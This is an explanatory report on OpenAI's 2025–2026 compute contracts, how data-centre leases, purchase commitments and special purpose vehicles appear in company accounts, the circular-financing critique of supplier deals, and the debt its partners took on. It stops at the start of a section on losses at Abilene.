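# OpenAI's "light balance sheet" compute strategy and the fear of an AI bubble, 2025–2026

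## How computing power is bought, financed and shown in company accounts

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rents most of the computing power it uses to train and run its AI models. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), described a policy of keeping the company's balance sheet (the statement of what it owns and owes) light by leaving ownership to partners, under contracts that let OpenAI shift between suppliers and types of hardware. Whether this policy makes OpenAI financially safer depends on what it has promised those partners, and many promises do not appear on a balance sheet.

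### Who builds, who lends and who pays

The industry measures computing power, or compute, by the electricity it draws. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to a slide deck from Columbia Business School, a 200-megawatt site for training AI costs $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for substations and grid connections, and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Five such sites, which add up to a gigawatt, would cost $41 billion, with more than two thirds of that going to computing equipment.

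Much of the money spent on computing hardware ends up with chip makers, above all Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computing in AI. A chip maker earns its revenue on delivery, without having to wait for ChatGPT users to pay for anything.

Developing the building is a slower business. A developer finds land, secures a power supply, builds the shell and cooling system, and then collects rent. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, Moody's (2026) reports that US data-centre leases traditionally run for 10 to 15 years, but that AI tenants now sign shorter ones to match the life of the equipment they install.

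An AI company usually gets its computing power from a cloud company, which fills the data centre with chips, runs them and sells the use of them. The largest data-centre operators (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) are called hyperscalers, though Meta builds mainly for itself. Smaller specialists are called neoclouds, and they too may own little property. CoreWeave, the biggest of them, had $99.4 billion of contracted business in March 2026 and 49 data centres, nearly all leased from third parties, according to *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter Measured AI. The AI company, last in the chain, pays for access to the machines and sells subscriptions, advertising and metered use of its models. The companies before it in the chain all ultimately depend on money from its users, or from its investors while users pay too little to cover its costs.

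Lenders finance most of these businesses. Bank loans to individual projects are still the usual source of money for new data centres, according to the law firm Skadden's *Structured Finance Is Playing a Key Role*. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money without being banks, can put together very large sums, but they charge about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank would on a construction loan, according to an estimate in White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. Both kinds of lender want to know who will pay the rent, so a loan can depend on an AI company's contract even if that company borrows nothing. Another law firm, Clifford Chance (2026), describes operators that buy GPUs, lease out the capacity and borrow against the contracted income all at once, which works only if lenders can accept every contract in the structure from the outset.

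### Four ways to get the same capacity

A company that wants a gigawatt of computing capacity can own it, lease it, buy its output as a cloud service, or arrange for a separate company to own it. The company's accounts will differ in each case, even though the machines may be identical.

Owning the site is the simplest arrangement. The company pays for it through capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) and records the site as an asset and any loan as debt. It then charges the cost against profit over the asset's useful life, which accountants call depreciation. Moody's puts the useful life of a data centre's key technology at four to six years. *Building the AI Backbone* (2026), from the consultancy Uniqus, uses 25 to 40 years for buildings. An owner of AI equipment therefore has to earn back most of its money quickly.

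The word "lease" has a narrower meaning in accounting than in conversation. Under the rules of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US standards, a contract is a lease only if it gives the customer control of an identified asset. Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset* uses servers to explain what counts as identified. A right to use "Server ABC123" identifies an asset, but a right to use any of the supplier's servers that meet a certain specification does not, unless the supplier has only one that qualifies. A share of a larger facility counts if it is physically separate, like one floor of a building, or if it amounts to about 90% or more of the whole. If the supplier can swap the equipment throughout the contract without the customer's approval, and would profit from doing so, there is no identified asset and therefore no lease. The FASB added the profit condition to stop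 companies from inserting a swap clause purely for its accounting effect.

Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset* explains that control, the second half of the lease test, requires the customer to be entitled to substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset and to have the right to direct that use. A utility can buy all the electricity from a gas plant and still have no lease if the plant's owner decides how to run it. Likewise, whether an AI company that takes all of a data centre's capacity has a lease depends on who decides what the machines do. Companies with comparable facilities report them differently. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) found that PayPal counted data centres among its leases, while its competitor Block booked the cost of third-party facilities as a product development expense.

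Even a contract that is clearly a lease stays off the tenant's balance sheet until commencement, the date when the landlord makes the asset available. Before then, the tenant only has to describe significant leases in the notes to its accounts. At commencement, according to Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement*, the tenant records a liability equal to the present value of the remaining payments (their total after discounting for interest) and an asset for its right to use the property. However, if a future tenant controls the building during construction, for example because it holds an option to buy it, Deloitte treats that tenant as the owner from the start.

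The gap between signing a lease and recording it as a liability matters a great deal for data centres that take two or three years to build. In the five hyperscalers' latest filings at the end of 2025, Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease payments, including $662 billion for leases that had not begun. Murugaboopathy (2026) reported in *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* that the second figure had reached about $1.09 trillion by August 2026. The companies disclose these sums publicly in the notes to their accounts. David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts, told Fortune (2026) that the companies "have not yet received the services to trigger this liability", but that they will receive them.

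If a cloud service contract does not qualify as a lease, the customer does not record future years' payments as a liability on its balance sheet. It records each month's bill as an expense when it receives the service. The remaining payments are a purchase commitment, which accountants treat as an exchange that neither side has yet performed. Even if the remaining service becomes worth less than the customer must pay for it, the customer should generally not record the loss in advance unless a specific rule requires it, according to Deloitte's *Chapter 2 — Loss Contingencies and Commitments*.

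Companies disclose some of these commitments in the notes to their accounts. The strictest kind is take-or-pay, under which the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it takes what it ordered. According to KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), a buyer must disclose such a commitment if it cannot readily cancel the contract, more than a year remains, and the parties negotiated the deal as part of arranging finance for the facilities that will supply the buyer. The note must give the contract's term and the fixed amount due, both in total and, where the buyer can work it out, for each of the next five years. A buyer that does not know its supplier borrowed against the contract does not have to find out. Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must also discuss material cash requirements elsewhere in their filings.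 OpenAI was privately held when Friar wrote and published neither the notes nor this discussion.

The fourth route is a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. In the usual structure, according to White & Case, a hyperscaler takes a minority stake in a joint venture, a private credit firm takes the majority, and the joint venture owns the vehicle. The loan is often non-recourse, which means an unpaid lender can claim the project but not the sponsors' other assets.

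A company must consolidate the vehicle, that is, add all its assets and debts to its own, if it has power over the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from it. Deloitte points out that the second condition is easier to meet than the test for leases, where the customer needs nearly all the benefit. Consolidation therefore usually depends on who has power, and if unrelated parties truly share it, none of them consolidates. KPMG warns that even a buyer with no shares in a supplier may have to consolidate it, because a purchase commitment alone can give the buyer enough of an interest.

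The vehicle financing Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana raised $27 billion in loans and $3 billion in equity from the investment firm Blue Owl, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. Meta agreed to rent the site from 2029, at first for four years and about $12.3 billion, with options to stay for up to 20 years. To reassure investors, it also agreed to pay the difference if it leaves and the property is worth less than a set threshold, which starts near $28 billion and falls over time. At the end of 2025 Meta had recorded no liability for this guarantee because it did not consider a payment probable. A tenant also records no rent beyond the first term unless renewal is "reasonably certain". Moody's objects that Meta is quite likely to bear one of these costs, because it will either stay and pay more rent or leave and perhaps pay on the guarantee,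 yet its accounts can properly omit both. Moody's says it may add its own estimate to Meta's debt. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

The FASB opened a research project on data-centre investment and private credit in April 2026 and may propose changes to accounting standards, CFO Dive reported. A month later, Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, urged companies to explain how the pieces of a transaction fit together, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026).

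### An invented example: one gigawatt for $50 billion

Suppose an AI company needs a 1 GW site that costs $50 billion. The figures in this example are invented, but the proportions are realistic. Chips and other equipment cost $35 billion and last five years. Buildings and power supply cost $15 billion and last 30 years. Their 30% share of the total is at the low end of the 30% to 50% range that the law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives for physical and electrical plant. Electricity and upkeep cost $1 billion a year, and loans carry 8% interest.

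In the first case, the company owns the site and borrows all $50 billion. It repays $7 billion at the end of each year, which pays off the equipment's share of the loan in five years. Its first-year expenses are $7.5 billion of depreciation, $4 billion of interest and the $1 billion of running costs.

In the second case, a partner borrows the $50 billion, builds the same site and charges the AI company $13 billion a year for five years, $12 billion for the site and $1 billion for electricity and upkeep. The contract is take-or-pay, so the company owes the money even if it doesn't use the site. If the contract is a lease, it counts as a finance lease, because the five $12 billion payments have a present value of about $48 billion at 8%, more than 90% of the site's cost. The company then records expenses much as an owner would, with $9.6 billion of amortization and $3.8 billion of interest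 in the first year, plus running costs. If the contract is a service, the company expenses the $13 billion each year.

| Billions of dollars | Owned with borrowed money | Rented, as a lease | Rented, as a cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset on the opening day | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Debt or lease liability on the opening day | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Expense in year one | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13 |
| Cash paid in year one | 12 | 13 | 13 |
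| Fixed payments over five years | 49.4, with 15 of the loan still owed | 65 | 65 |
| Who owes the construction loan | The AI company | The partner | The partner |

The last column is the most complete example of a light balance sheet. The company has promised $65 billion, but the column shows no debt and no assets.

If demand falls by half, the site brings in $10 billion a year from customers instead of the $20 billion it would earn at full use. The owner pays out $12 billion in the first year, leaving it $2 billion short. It can sell chips, rent out the idle half or, if the loan is non-recourse, hand the site to the lenders. The renter pays $13 billion a year, leaving it $3 billion short in each of the five years. It owes the same amount whether its accountants called the contract a lease or a service. It has no site to sell, and it can pass on the spare capacity only if the contract allows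 it.

The advantage of renting is that the renter can leave after five years, while the partner still owes $15 billion on a building full of old chips. Until then, the partner is safe as long as the renter has cash. If the renter runs out, the partner has to find a new customer for the site or miss its own loan payments, passing the loss on to its lenders.

A different contract would change the result much more than a different accounting label. If the AI company could hand back half the capacity when demand fell, its bill would drop to $6.5 billion and it would have $3.5 billion left over. The partner would then collect $6.5 billion but owe $12 billion in payments in the first year. This flexibility moves the cost of idle machines from the customer to the supplier, so a supplier with its own lenders has good reason to refuse it or charge for it. Friar's claim about flexible contracts therefore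 matters more than the claim about a light balance sheet, and only the cancellation terms can show whether it is true.

### Three measures that are easy to misread

The figure of more than $20 billion that Friar gives for 2025 is annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not the total for the year. December revenue of $1.7 billion gives an annualized figure of $20.4 billion. If monthly revenue rose to that level in equal steps from $0.5 billion in January, actual revenue for the year would be $13.2 billion.

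Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash it takes in. For example, a company that spends $28 billion on running costs and $2 billion on capital expenditure, and receives $20 billion from customers, burns $10 billion. An AI company that rents its compute can have very little capital expenditure and a very large cash burn, because rent counts as a running cost.

Contracted backlog is revenue that a supplier has under contract but has not yet earned. Companies report it in filings as remaining performance obligations. The partner in the example has a backlog of $65 billion at signing and $52 billion a year after opening, once it has earned $13 billion. The supplier's backlog is the customer's purchase commitment, so its value depends on the customer's ability to pay.

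### What people mean by a bubble

People who worry about an AI bubble may mean any of three events. One is a fall in share prices that had risen far above what later earnings could justify. Shareholders bear that loss, and the data centres keep running. In a January 2026 bulletin, the BIS (2026) wrote that share prices had run far ahead of debt pricing and that the boom's survival depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations. It nevertheless judged the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate.

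Overbuilding means building more computing capacity than customers will use at a price that covers its cost. The loss falls on whoever owes fixed payments for the capacity or holds the unpaid loans, while buyers of compute may gain as prices drop. Share prices can halve without any overbuilding if investors paid too much for businesses that were doing well.

A single company can also become insolvent, meaning that it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. OpenAI could fail even with every data centre full, if its costs exceeded its revenue and investors stopped covering the difference. It could also survive a glut of computing capacity, if its suppliers agreed to take back capacity or its investors kept funding it. Overbuilding, falling share prices and insolvency can trigger one another, because a company that burns cash needs to sell new shares, which is harder when share prices fall. But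 each requires different evidence. Waiting lists for compute are evidence against overbuilding but do not show whether OpenAI can pay its bills, and a collapse in Nvidia's shares would not show that anyone had built too much.

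## The contracts OpenAI signed in 2025

Until January 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor since 2019, was its exclusive cloud supplier, so OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft chose to build. On January 21, 2025, Microsoft replaced that exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which gave it the first chance to supply any new capacity (Microsoft, 2025). It also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training models. OpenAI made a large new commitment, of undisclosed size, to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, remained exclusive to Azure. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on a project announced the same day.

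Over the next twelve months OpenAI announced a series of deals with cloud companies, chip makers and developers. The partners described them all in much the same language, although some were signed purchase contracts and others were plans that either side could drop.

### Stargate, CoreWeave and Oracle

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate, the January project, as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in US data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were to be OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Construction had begun in Texas, but the partners were still finalizing definitive agreements. The $500 billion was therefore a target for investment in buildings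 and equipment by Stargate's backers, not an amount OpenAI owed.

By July, OpenAI was instead using the name Stargate for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which covered its data-centre work with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave and even some of Microsoft's cloud services (*Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle*, 2025). It also now described the January plan as a "commitment" to invest $500 billion in 10 GW, though it had given no figure in gigawatts in January.

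The CoreWeave contracts were much smaller and more definite. OpenAI agreed to pay up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, then added up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, for a total that CoreWeave put at about $22.4 billion. OpenAI also received $350 million of CoreWeave's stock with the first contract, according to The Block's *CoreWeave agrees to infrastructure deal worth up to $11.9 billion with OpenAI* (2025). The March commitment runs through October 2030 and the May one through April 2029, according to the financial news site TipRanks, which cited CoreWeave's disclosures. OpenAI orders reserved capacity, and its obligation to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering that capacity and keeping it available. CoreWeave sells most of its capacity on take-or-pay terms, so OpenAI might be excused from paying if delivery is late, but probably not if demand for ChatGPT is weak.

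Oracle's contract has the highest published price, and its details emerged in stages. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in June 2025 Oracle disclosed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from its fiscal year 2028, without naming the customer. In July OpenAI announced that Oracle would develop 4.5 GW of capacity for it. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $30 billion a year, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. In September OpenAI (2025) published a figure of more than $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 GW, which averages more than $60 billion a year, over twice what the Journal had reported. The announcements don't explain the difference. Payments may rise steeply as sites open, or the $30 billion may have covered only part of the capacity.

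Oracle leases some of the buildings. At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, a joint venture of Blue Owl and the developer Crusoe built the data centre and leases it to Oracle for 17 years, according to *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*, a Financial Times article published in The Irish Times. Oracle installs the chips and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI. It is also leasing a New Mexico site from a Blue Owl vehicle and working with another developer, Vantage, in Wisconsin. Oracle would finance the three new sites where it is OpenAI's partner, according to a New York Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025). If the leases there are as long as the one at Abilene, Oracle could owe rent for more than a decade after OpenAI's five-year contract ends.

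SoftBank and OpenAI planned to develop two more sites, in Ohio and Texas, which could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. OpenAI said in September that these sites, together with the Oracle sites, Abilene and CoreWeave's projects, brought Stargate to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

### Nvidia's letter of intent

On September 22, 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Nvidia announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. A letter of intent outlines a proposed deal and usually does not commit either party to completing it. Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt goes into service. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, and the companies expected to settle the details of the deal within weeks.

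Ten weeks later, Nvidia and OpenAI had still not signed the $100 billion deal. On December 2, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement" (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that there was no assurance the investment would go ahead on the expected terms, or at all. Kress said OpenAI wanted to buy Nvidia's chips directly, but it was still getting them through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*).

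The plan became the standard example of a supplier paying its own customer. Suppose Nvidia splits the $100 billion evenly, at $10 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI, or a cloud company acting for it, orders a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. The Columbia Business School costings imply about $28 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt, while some analysts expected the whole deal to bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia delivers the systems and books the sale. As the systems start up, it pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares, or about 2% of the company at its late-2025 valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI can put that money towards the equipment, or towards the rent if a cloud company bought it. The process then repeats for the next gigawatt.

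In one round, Nvidia receives $28 billion to $50 billion and invests $10 billion in OpenAI shares, in effect funding between a fifth and a little over a third of its own sale. OpenAI gets capital that it never has to repay or pay interest on, but its existing shareholders own less of the company. OpenAI or its partners must still raise the rest of the price, plus the cost of the building and the electricity. They need much of that money early, because Nvidia invests only as the machines go into service.

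Nvidia stands to keep a huge customer that rival chipmakers are competing for, and to share in the profits if OpenAI succeeds. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both that customer and money on its investment.

### AMD's warrant

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, offered OpenAI a stake in AMD. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing that US companies use to report major events, OpenAI made a "binding commitment" on October 5 to buy 1 GW of AMD's MI450 chips, either directly or through third parties such as cloud companies. The publicized total was 6 GW, but AMD reported no binding commitment for the other 5 GW.

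To encourage OpenAI to buy its chips, AMD issued the company a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Sarah Friar signed the warrant for OpenAI.

The shares vest, meaning that OpenAI earns the right to them, in several batches. The first vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and the last only once OpenAI and its partners have bought all six. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last batch, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can claim any vested shares. AMD blacked out the schedule in the public version, so outsiders don't know the terms for the batches in between. Any shares that OpenAI is not yet entitled to claim are cancelled on October 5, 2030, or earlier if AMD terminates the supply agreement for cause.

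RTÉ reported that AMD had 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267 billion when the companies announced the deal, which works out to about $165 a share. If the warrant vests in six equal batches, one per gigawatt, and the share price is still $165 when the first batch vests, OpenAI would pay about $267,000 for shares worth $4.4 billion. That would amount to a 16% discount if a gigawatt of AMD equipment costs $28 billion. At $600 a share, the final batch would be worth $16 billion, more than half the cost of a gigawatt of equipment. If OpenAI kept all its shares until the final batch vested at that price, it would have paid $1.6 million for shares worth $96 billion.

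OpenAI can sell the shares once it receives them, subject to some limits, and use the money to pay for chips. The two companies agreed to treat the arrangement as a sales discount for tax purposes. AMD pays no cash for the discount, but its shareholders bear the cost, because issuing 160 million new shares would reduce their stake to about 91% of the company. OpenAI would receive all of those shares only if AMD's share price had more than tripled, by which time the existing shares would have gained about $705 billion in value. That gain would support AMD's description of the partnership as "a true win-win".

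If enthusiasm for AI fades and AMD's shares miss their targets, OpenAI will lose the later discounts under the arrangement. Investors would probably become less willing to fund OpenAI at the same time, but it would still have to buy the first gigawatt, since that commitment does not depend on the share price.

### Broadcom, Microsoft, Amazon and Cerebras

A week after the AMD deal, OpenAI (2025) announced a 10 GW project with the chip company Broadcom, with OpenAI designing the AI chips. Broadcom (2025) planned to install racks of them from the second half of 2026 to the end of 2029, in OpenAI's own facilities and in partners' data centres. The companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips. TipRanks and the trade publication Verdict reported that they had signed only a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet summarizes the main points the parties mean to put into a later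 contract. The companies disclosed no price.

Microsoft's new agreement, on October 28, was firmer. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services", on top of its earlier commitments, but gave no period for the spending. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which left OpenAI free to buy computing power from anyone. Microsoft also backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. The API would remain exclusive to Azure until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, and an independent panel would verify any such claim. The two companies amended their partnership again in 2026.

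OpenAI used its new freedom within a week, announcing on November 3 a $38 billion, seven-year commitment to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business (OpenAI, 2025). The deal covers access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs in Amazon's data centres, with all capacity due by the end of 2026. Amazon was only a supplier at this point, but the following February it agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would also use 2 GW of capacity on Amazon's own Trainium chips.

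The last deal in the series came on January 14, 2026, with Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors that can run trained models very fast. Cerebras (2026) announced a multi-year agreement for 750 megawatts. It will host the systems and install them in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). The $10 billion figure came from unnamed people familiar with the deal.

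The table gives the terms as they stood when the companies announced them. An asterisk marks details that come only from press reports.

| Deal | Size | Period | Who builds and owns | What was binding | What could release a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion of investment, later put at 10 GW | Four years | Varies by site | Nothing disclosed; definitive agreements still to come | No binding terms disclosed |
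| CoreWeave, March to September 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion | To October 2030 for the first $11.9 billion; to April 2029 for the next $4 billion | CoreWeave, mostly in leased buildings | OpenAI's payments for reserved capacity | CoreWeave failing to deliver or keep capacity available |
| Oracle, July 2025 | Up to 4.5 GW; over $300 billion | Five years | Oracle supplies the computing; developers own some of the sites* | A signed agreement, terms unpublished | Not disclosed |
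| Nvidia, September 2025 | At least 10 GW; up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI | From late 2026, no end date | Not settled | Nothing yet; a letter of intent | Either side could decline to sign |
| AMD, October 2025 | 6 GW | Warrant expires October 2030 | OpenAI or third parties buy the chips | The first 1 GW | AMD can end the supply agreement for cause; other terms not disclosed |
| Broadcom, October 2025 | 10 GW; price not disclosed | Late 2026 to end of 2029 | OpenAI designs the chips; Broadcom helps develop and install them | Chip development and supply agreements; only a term sheet for the racks | Not disclosed |
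| Microsoft, October 2025 | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Microsoft supplies the cloud service | The purchase of Azure services | Not disclosed |
| AWS, November 2025 | $38 billion | Seven years | Amazon | The $38 billion commitment | Not disclosed |
| Cerebras, January 2026 | 750 megawatts; over $10 billion* | Through 2028 | Cerebras builds and hosts | A signed agreement, terms unpublished | Not disclosed |

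The last column, which would show how flexible the contracts are, has the least information. Even AMD, which published its warrant almost in full, did not attach the supply agreement that governs the purchases. In 2025, no one could have worked out from these documents what OpenAI would owe if it needed half as much computing power.

### Why critics called the deals circular

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which then buys from the supplier. Nvidia's plan was the clearest example, tying each instalment of funding to another gigawatt of Nvidia systems, according to the trade site Converge Digest. AMD's warrant is similar but uses shares instead of cash. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI while selling it $250 billion of cloud services.

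CoreWeave has its own circular financial ties. Nvidia sells it chips, owns some of its shares and must buy any capacity its customers don't use, under an order valued at $6.3 billion that runs through 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). OpenAI was both a customer and a shareholder of CoreWeave.

One of the critics' complaints was that sales figures could exaggerate demand for AI. An investor who sees Nvidia's revenue jump by $28 billion will probably take it as a sign that people want to use AI, but it is a weaker sign if $10 billion of that revenue began as Nvidia's own money.

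They also worried that Nvidia could lose its orders and its investment at the same time. If OpenAI collapsed after three of the ten gigawatts, Nvidia would lose the orders for the other seven, and its $30 billion of shares would be worth little or nothing. An ordinary supplier would lose only the orders and any unpaid bills.

The deals and share prices can also affect each other. Nvidia's shares rose 4% on news of the letter of intent, before anyone had signed a contract. A higher AMD share price makes the warrant more valuable, which increases OpenAI's ability to buy more AMD chips. Those purchases may push the price up again. A falling price would have the opposite effect.

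The companies replied that the demand was real and the incentives sensible. AMD said the warrant would "further align strategic interests". Nvidia said its agreement with CoreWeave guaranteed that computing capacity would be available when needed. Kress told investors that Nvidia's sales outlook for 2025 and 2026 included nothing from the new OpenAI deal, and Huang later said that Nvidia would consider each OpenAI funding round separately. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the shortage of compute was the biggest constraint on its growth.

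Some of this is persuasive. The chips in a circular deal exist and somebody uses them, so the sale is not a sham. Even on the figures least favourable to Nvidia, nearly two thirds of the money for each gigawatt's equipment would have to come from other sources. The Nvidia loop was still only a plan at the end of 2025, so it cannot explain the sales Nvidia had already made.

OpenAI's reply is weaker because a shortage of compute shows only that people want the service at the price OpenAI charges, which was below cost. Altman had said earlier in 2025 that ChatGPT was still losing money, according to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*. Supplier money lets a company sell below cost for longer. Whether that is a sound investment or a way of postponing losses depends on what users eventually pay, which the 2025 deals could not establish.

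### How the total reached $1.4 trillion

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years," ITPro reported. He expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030.

Altman did not break down the $1.4 trillion, but the public figures allow a rough reconstruction. The cloud contracts with published prices total about $610 billion: $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $38 billion for AWS and $22.4 billion for CoreWeave. That leaves about $790 billion. The three chip deals, with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, cover 26 GW, so the remainder is roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, close to the $28 billion that the Columbia figures imply for computing equipment. Altman may have calculated the total differently, but it is hard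 to reach without counting the chip deals at close to their full size.

Most of that total was not binding. Nvidia's 10 GW was covered by a letter of intent and the Broadcom racks by a term sheet, while five of AMD's six gigawatts depended on OpenAI choosing to buy more. The Financial Times, in the article the Irish Times carried, wrote that OpenAI had "signed" $1.4 trillion of deals, but "signed" was too strong a word for these agreements. Even the $610 billion includes two deals with terms that the companies described as "up to" a maximum (CoreWeave's price and Oracle's capacity), and it combines contracts of five years, seven years and no stated length.

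A total like this can also count the same machines twice. OpenAI was getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies, so a GPU in an Oracle data centre could be counted once in Nvidia's 10 GW and again in the price OpenAI pays Oracle. ARY News' *OpenAI signs $38 bn infrastructure deal with cloud giant AWS* cited outside estimates of about $1 trillion that listed Oracle's $300 billion alongside Stargate's $500 billion, even though OpenAI counted its Oracle sites as part of Stargate. Adding those two figures also mixes the money for building Stargate's data centres with the price OpenAI pays Oracle to use them.

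Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, nearly nine times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because the payments would start low and grow as data centres opened, and OpenAI expected its revenue to grow too. Raising annualized revenue from $20 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2030, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, would take steady growth of 58% a year for five years. If revenue then stayed at that level, it would total about $1 trillion from 2026 to 2033, which is $400 billion less than the commitments, even before salaries and other expenses. To cover the commitments from revenue, OpenAI would have to grow faster than that or keep growing well after 2030.

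Even without the chip deals, OpenAI could not have paid for its cloud contracts from the revenue it had. Those contracts total $610 billion, an average of $76 billion a year over eight years, which is almost four times OpenAI's annualized revenue. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year over five years.

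## Partners' borrowing and the dispute over a government guarantee, late 2025

OpenAI could sign contracts of this size because other companies borrowed to fulfil them. On November 28, 2025, the Financial Times estimated, in the article that The Irish Times carried, that OpenAI's partners were on course to owe almost $100 billion tied to the company. OpenAI itself had very little debt and had not yet used a $4 billion credit line it had arranged with several US banks in 2024. "That's been kind of the strategy," a senior OpenAI executive told the newspaper. "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?"

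Three weeks earlier, Friar had suggested that the US government also take on some of this risk, but withdrew the idea within hours.

### What made up the $96 billion

The newspaper's figures add up to $96 billion, of which about $58 billion had already been borrowed. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or help build its data centres. Blue Owl, Crusoe and other infrastructure companies relied on deals with OpenAI to service about $28 billion of loans. A group of banks was still negotiating to lend the remaining $38 billion to Oracle and Vantage for sites in Texas and Wisconsin.

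These debts depend on OpenAI in different ways. SoftBank borrowed to buy OpenAI shares, so it would lose money if the shares fell, even if OpenAI paid every supplier on time. Oracle sold $18 billion of ordinary corporate bonds, which it must repay from whatever income it has. The $28 billion consists of two project loans, about $10 billion for Abilene and $18 billion for the New Mexico site. The borrowers need Oracle's rent to repay them.

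The true total may have been higher. CoreWeave had borrowed more than $10 billion to lease data centres for Microsoft, which might pass some of that capacity on to OpenAI. Analysts at KeyBanc expected Oracle to need $100 billion over four years for its OpenAI contracts. But a person close to SoftBank said several billion dollars of its borrowing that year had gone towards redeeming old bonds.

OpenAI had promised to pay for the capacity, so it was at risk if its revenue fell short. The article's claim that it benefited "without taking on financial risks itself" therefore goes too far. OpenAI's partners, however, did the borrowing and owed the interest, and the banks that financed the buildings had no claim on OpenAI's own assets under those loans.

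Investors were already charging more to insure some of those partners' debt. *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt, highlighting growing risks* (Edwards, 2025) cited Deutsche Bank's figures for five-year credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. Between late September and late November, the annual cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt rose by about $60,000 to $104,000, and the cost of insuring the same amount of CoreWeave's rose by about $280,000 to around $640,000. CoreWeave had $14 billion of debt and $39.1 billion of future data-centre leases, but expected revenue of only about $5 billion for the year.

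### Who would lose money at Abilene

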